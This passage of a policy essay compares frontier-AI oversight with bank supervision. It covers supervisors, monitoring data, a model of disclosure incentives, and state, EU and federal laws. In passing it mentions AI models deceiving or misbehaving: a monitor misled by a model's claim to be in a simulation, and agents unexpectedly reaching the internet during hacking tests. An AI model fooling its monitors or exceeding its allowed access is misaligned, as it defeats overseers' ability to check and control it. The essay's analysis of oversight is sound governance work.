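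Monitoring's dependence on the company is harder to fix. An outside overseer who receives only a summary is worse off than a bank supervisor with a Call Report, who at least gets the same figures from every bank. Monitoring therefore works best as the main method when the harm is reversible, the developer itself runs the model, and outsiders can check the monitor.

### Supervising the whole company

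In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that public supervisors of AI, like bank supervisors, should have broad powers to gather information and discretion over how to use it. Governments should not choose a single test or data source in advance. Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision.

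The supervisors would begin with regular reports on safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

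Wills thinks this suits AI because fixed rules would soon become outdated and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could learn about the industry now and restrict it only if the evidence became worrying. They would also see powerful models that a company uses internally but has not announced.

Some supporters go further and want "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a team works on one company and constantly receives information from it. Tests at launch suit products that are most dangerous when they reach the market, but AI companies may take their largest risks between launches, for instance when a new model starts helping to build the next one. A permanent team would be there to see this, and could also ask unexpected questions, which are harder to prepare for than a standard test.

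As in banking, such a team could work from outside the company's offices. It might have to visit to examine a model's weights, so that no copy leaves the building.

A team of 20 at each of five companies would cost about $38 million a year at the OCC's rough rate of $200 an hour. Teams as large as the OCC's at JPMorgan in 2012 would cost about $124 million. AI experts would cost more, but these sums are small for such large companies, which could pay fees as banks do. Hiring enough experts may be harder than funding them. Khan expects a shortage of experts to limit a federal evaluator more than a shortage of computing power.

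Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) acknowledges that supervision has serious drawbacks. Supervisors could become too deferential to companies, especially if the companies offer them much higher salaries. They could also be arbitrary or overcautious, their duties could expand until they neglected the worst risks, and spies could target the secrets they hold. The paper therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and concludes that frontier AI meets this condition.

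Silicon Valley Bank poses a harder problem for this position than any item on that list. Its supervisors had wide access and legal powers but acted too slowly. Supervisors of AI would face the same doubts about overruling a successful company on uncertain evidence, with even less agreement on what counts as unsafe. Deadlines for acting on a finding would reduce the risk of delay but also remove some of the discretion that Wills values.

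Examining the same question at every company at once, a practice from bank supervision, could help with both capture and inexperience. For example, supervisors could compare how each developer contains its hacking tests. A team that has become too friendly with one developer would then have to explain why it accepted safeguards that other teams considered inadequate.

### Using monitoring data to direct inspectors

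Bank agencies combine data with visits by using off-site models to decide which banks to examine sooner. AI overseers could do something similar. Each company would regularly send them standard data, such as the number of serious flags from its monitors, how long staff took to resolve them, and which AI models had gained new tools or internet access. A sudden change would lead to an inspection or new tests.

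This would make better use of scarce experts than examining everything equally. It could also affect companies before inspectors arrive, as supervisors' questions to lenders seem to have done in Brazil.

Five companies are too few for a statistical model that ranks companies by risk, but each one runs a huge number of tests, training runs and internal projects. Inspectors could use data to choose which of these to examine within each company. Without a record of past failures, they would have to begin with simple screens, as bank supervisors do for new risks. One screen might flag any test in which an agent unexpectedly reached the internet.

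The obvious danger is that inspectors will look only where the company's data point. A monitor that trusted a model's claim to be in a simulation, as one of Anthropic's did, would direct them away from the worst case. To guard against this, overseers could choose some inspections at random and compare the results:

usefulness of the data = share of directed inspections that find a problem ÷ share of random inspections that find one

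If inspections directed by monitoring data find problems 30 percent of the time and random ones 10 percent, the data triple the inspectors' success rate. Similar rates would mean that the data are not helping. The random inspections would also give the first real estimate of how many problems monitoring misses. Overseers might need several hundred random inspections for a reliable figure, which is feasible for test runs but not for whole companies.

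Dividing AI oversight between testing and monitoring is so far only a plausible design. The bank agencies built theirs on decades of common reports and legal access, and AI overseers would need both before they could copy it. They would also need a rule requiring someone to respond to each serious warning.

### When closer monitoring makes a company learn less

Seeing more does not always help overseers, though all four positions assume it does. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows that this is true even if looking costs the regulator nothing, because a company that expects a regulator to see all its research may choose not to investigate a risk.

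In their example, a bank can spend $1 on a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The bank also owes $1. If the project fails and the bank can't repay its debt, its lenders bear part of the loss, so shareholders like some projects that are bad for society. Four situations are equally likely:

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected gain to society | Expected gain to shareholders |
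|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −80 cents | −17 cents |
| B | 40% | −20 cents | +22 cents |
| C | 40% | −20 cents | −8 cents |
| D | 80% | +60 cents | +60 cents |

The project is equally risky in B and C, but the bank has fewer other assets in B, so its lenders would bear more of the loss.

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in D, but has to rely on the bank's research to know which situation the bank is in. The bank can build a detailed risk model that identifies the situation exactly, or a rough one that shows only whether it is A. With the rough model, the regulator will allow the project in B, C and D, because the project's average value across the three is slightly positive. The next table shows the average gains across all four situations.

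| What happens | Bank invests in | Gain to shareholders | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator sees everything, bank builds the detailed model | D | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| Regulator sees everything, bank builds only the rough model | B, C and D | 18.5 cents | 5 cents |
| Regulator sees only the rough model, bank also builds the detailed one | B and D | 20.5 cents | 10 cents |

Society would do best with the first outcome, but a bank under full monitoring prefers the second, so it builds only the rough model. If the regulator agrees not to look at everything, the bank builds the detailed model for its own use and avoids the bad investment in C, so society gains 10 cents instead of 5.

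The answer changes if the bank owes only 80 cents. Its shareholders then bear more of the losses, so they gain more from accurate information. Under full monitoring they would earn 15 cents with the detailed model and 12.5 cents with the rough one, so the bank builds the detailed one anyway and the regulator should look at everything. Leitner and Yilmaz find that close monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from learning more, and that less monitoring can be better in between. A bank that gains a great deal will do the research however closely it is monitored. If the bank gains very little, the regulator could encourage research only by looking so rarely that the regulator would learn little.

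The same reasoning could apply to AI developers, but only if a developer wants to release some models that the overseer would stop and can avoid learning about a danger. The overseer would also have to depend on the developer's research and be able to use it against the company.

These conditions probably don't hold for hacking ability. Developers measure coding skill because customers pay for it, and government institutes can run their own hacking tests. The conditions seem more likely to hold for rare deception, or for misconduct in old records, because searching for either is expensive and may produce only bad news. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts, it risked finding incidents that it would have to explain to victims and the public. A company that expected a large fine for each incident might decide not to search.

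Leitner and Yilmaz did not test their theory on data. They cite studies in which banks seem to have given regulators optimistic risk estimates. In Germany, for example, banks that used their own models reported lower risks on loans that in fact defaulted more often. This is evidence that companies choose what to show, but not that monitoring makes them learn less. Italian banks hired more staff for their control units after inspections, which suggests the opposite.

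The theory also assumes that a regulator can promise to look at only part of the evidence and keep that promise. Keeping it would be hard in AI, since politicians would demand all the evidence after a serious incident.

If the problem is real, there are solutions besides hiding evidence from overseers. A law can require certain tests and searches, so that a company can't choose to stay ignorant. Outsiders can also run their own tests. In the theory, better public information leads a bank to produce more information itself, because it gains less by staying ignorant.

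Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that penalising a bank for knowingly taking a bad risk can discourage it from finding out how risky a project is. Penalising it for a bad outcome, whatever it knew, encourages it to learn more, though it may also deter the bank from some good projects. For AI, this favours making developers liable for damage their models cause over punishing them only when their own records prove they knew of the risk.

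### What current laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the safety rules they follow and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires developers to publish a safety framework, but they must report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

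Both laws rely mainly on the company's own testing and monitoring. Their incident reports depend on monitoring in use, so they can cover only what the company notices. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's law, will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

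An audit differs from a new test of the model. An auditor may check whether a company followed its own safety rules without judging whether those rules were good enough. Khan raises this objection to a similar audit in a federal proposal and adds that the company hires and pays the auditor.

Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate has passed this requirement as part of an economic development bill, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), but the House version contains nothing like it. The requirement will lapse unless both chambers agree on a final text by January 5, 2027.

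The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is closer to bank supervision than the state laws are, because a public body can check what a company reports and act on what it finds.

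The attack on Hugging Face has already exposed gaps in these laws. OpenAI reported it to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI also notes recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal tests. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may soon have to take a position.

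### What Congress could add

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would put more weight on testing before release. The federal testing centre, then called CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before the public could use them. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan argues that this makes the rule weakest when the evaluator is busiest. A short extension after a missed deadline would be safer, though it would delay harmless models. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that Congress could remove those protections years before the federal tests were ready. Khan also questions OpenAI's plan for a new industry of certified private assessors, since government staff could examine five developers directly.

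In September, Senate negotiators considered a stronger version that would have let the government block certain unsafe models, with a right of appeal to a federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about who should run the tests, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that would also give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

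By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ mainly in who would test the models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations instead. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

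The SAFE AI Act comes closest to resident bank examination. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. If Leitner and Yilmaz are right, this liability should encourage companies to look for problems. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes combining nearly all of these methods. The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already follows some of the plan voluntarily, including a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate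 AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main kind of oversight | Who does most of the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety rules and incident reports | The company |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety rules and faster incident reports | The company |
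| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar duties, with a yearly audit | The company and an outside auditor |
| EU AI Act | In force | Company tests and incident reports, with public powers to inspect | The company, with checks by the Commission |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Proposal | Compulsory test before release | The federal government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies | The federal government |
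| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Evaluations, without binding federal standards | Independent organisations |
| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Tests, audits, embedded evaluators and waiting periods | Several outside bodies |

Amodei's waiting period is useful because it gives people time to test a model and read the records of its early use. Unlike the other measures, it finds nothing by itself. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, about as long as the proposed wait, to answer one question about the pace of research. Fourteen days would be enough for many automated tests, but not for an investigation of that kind.
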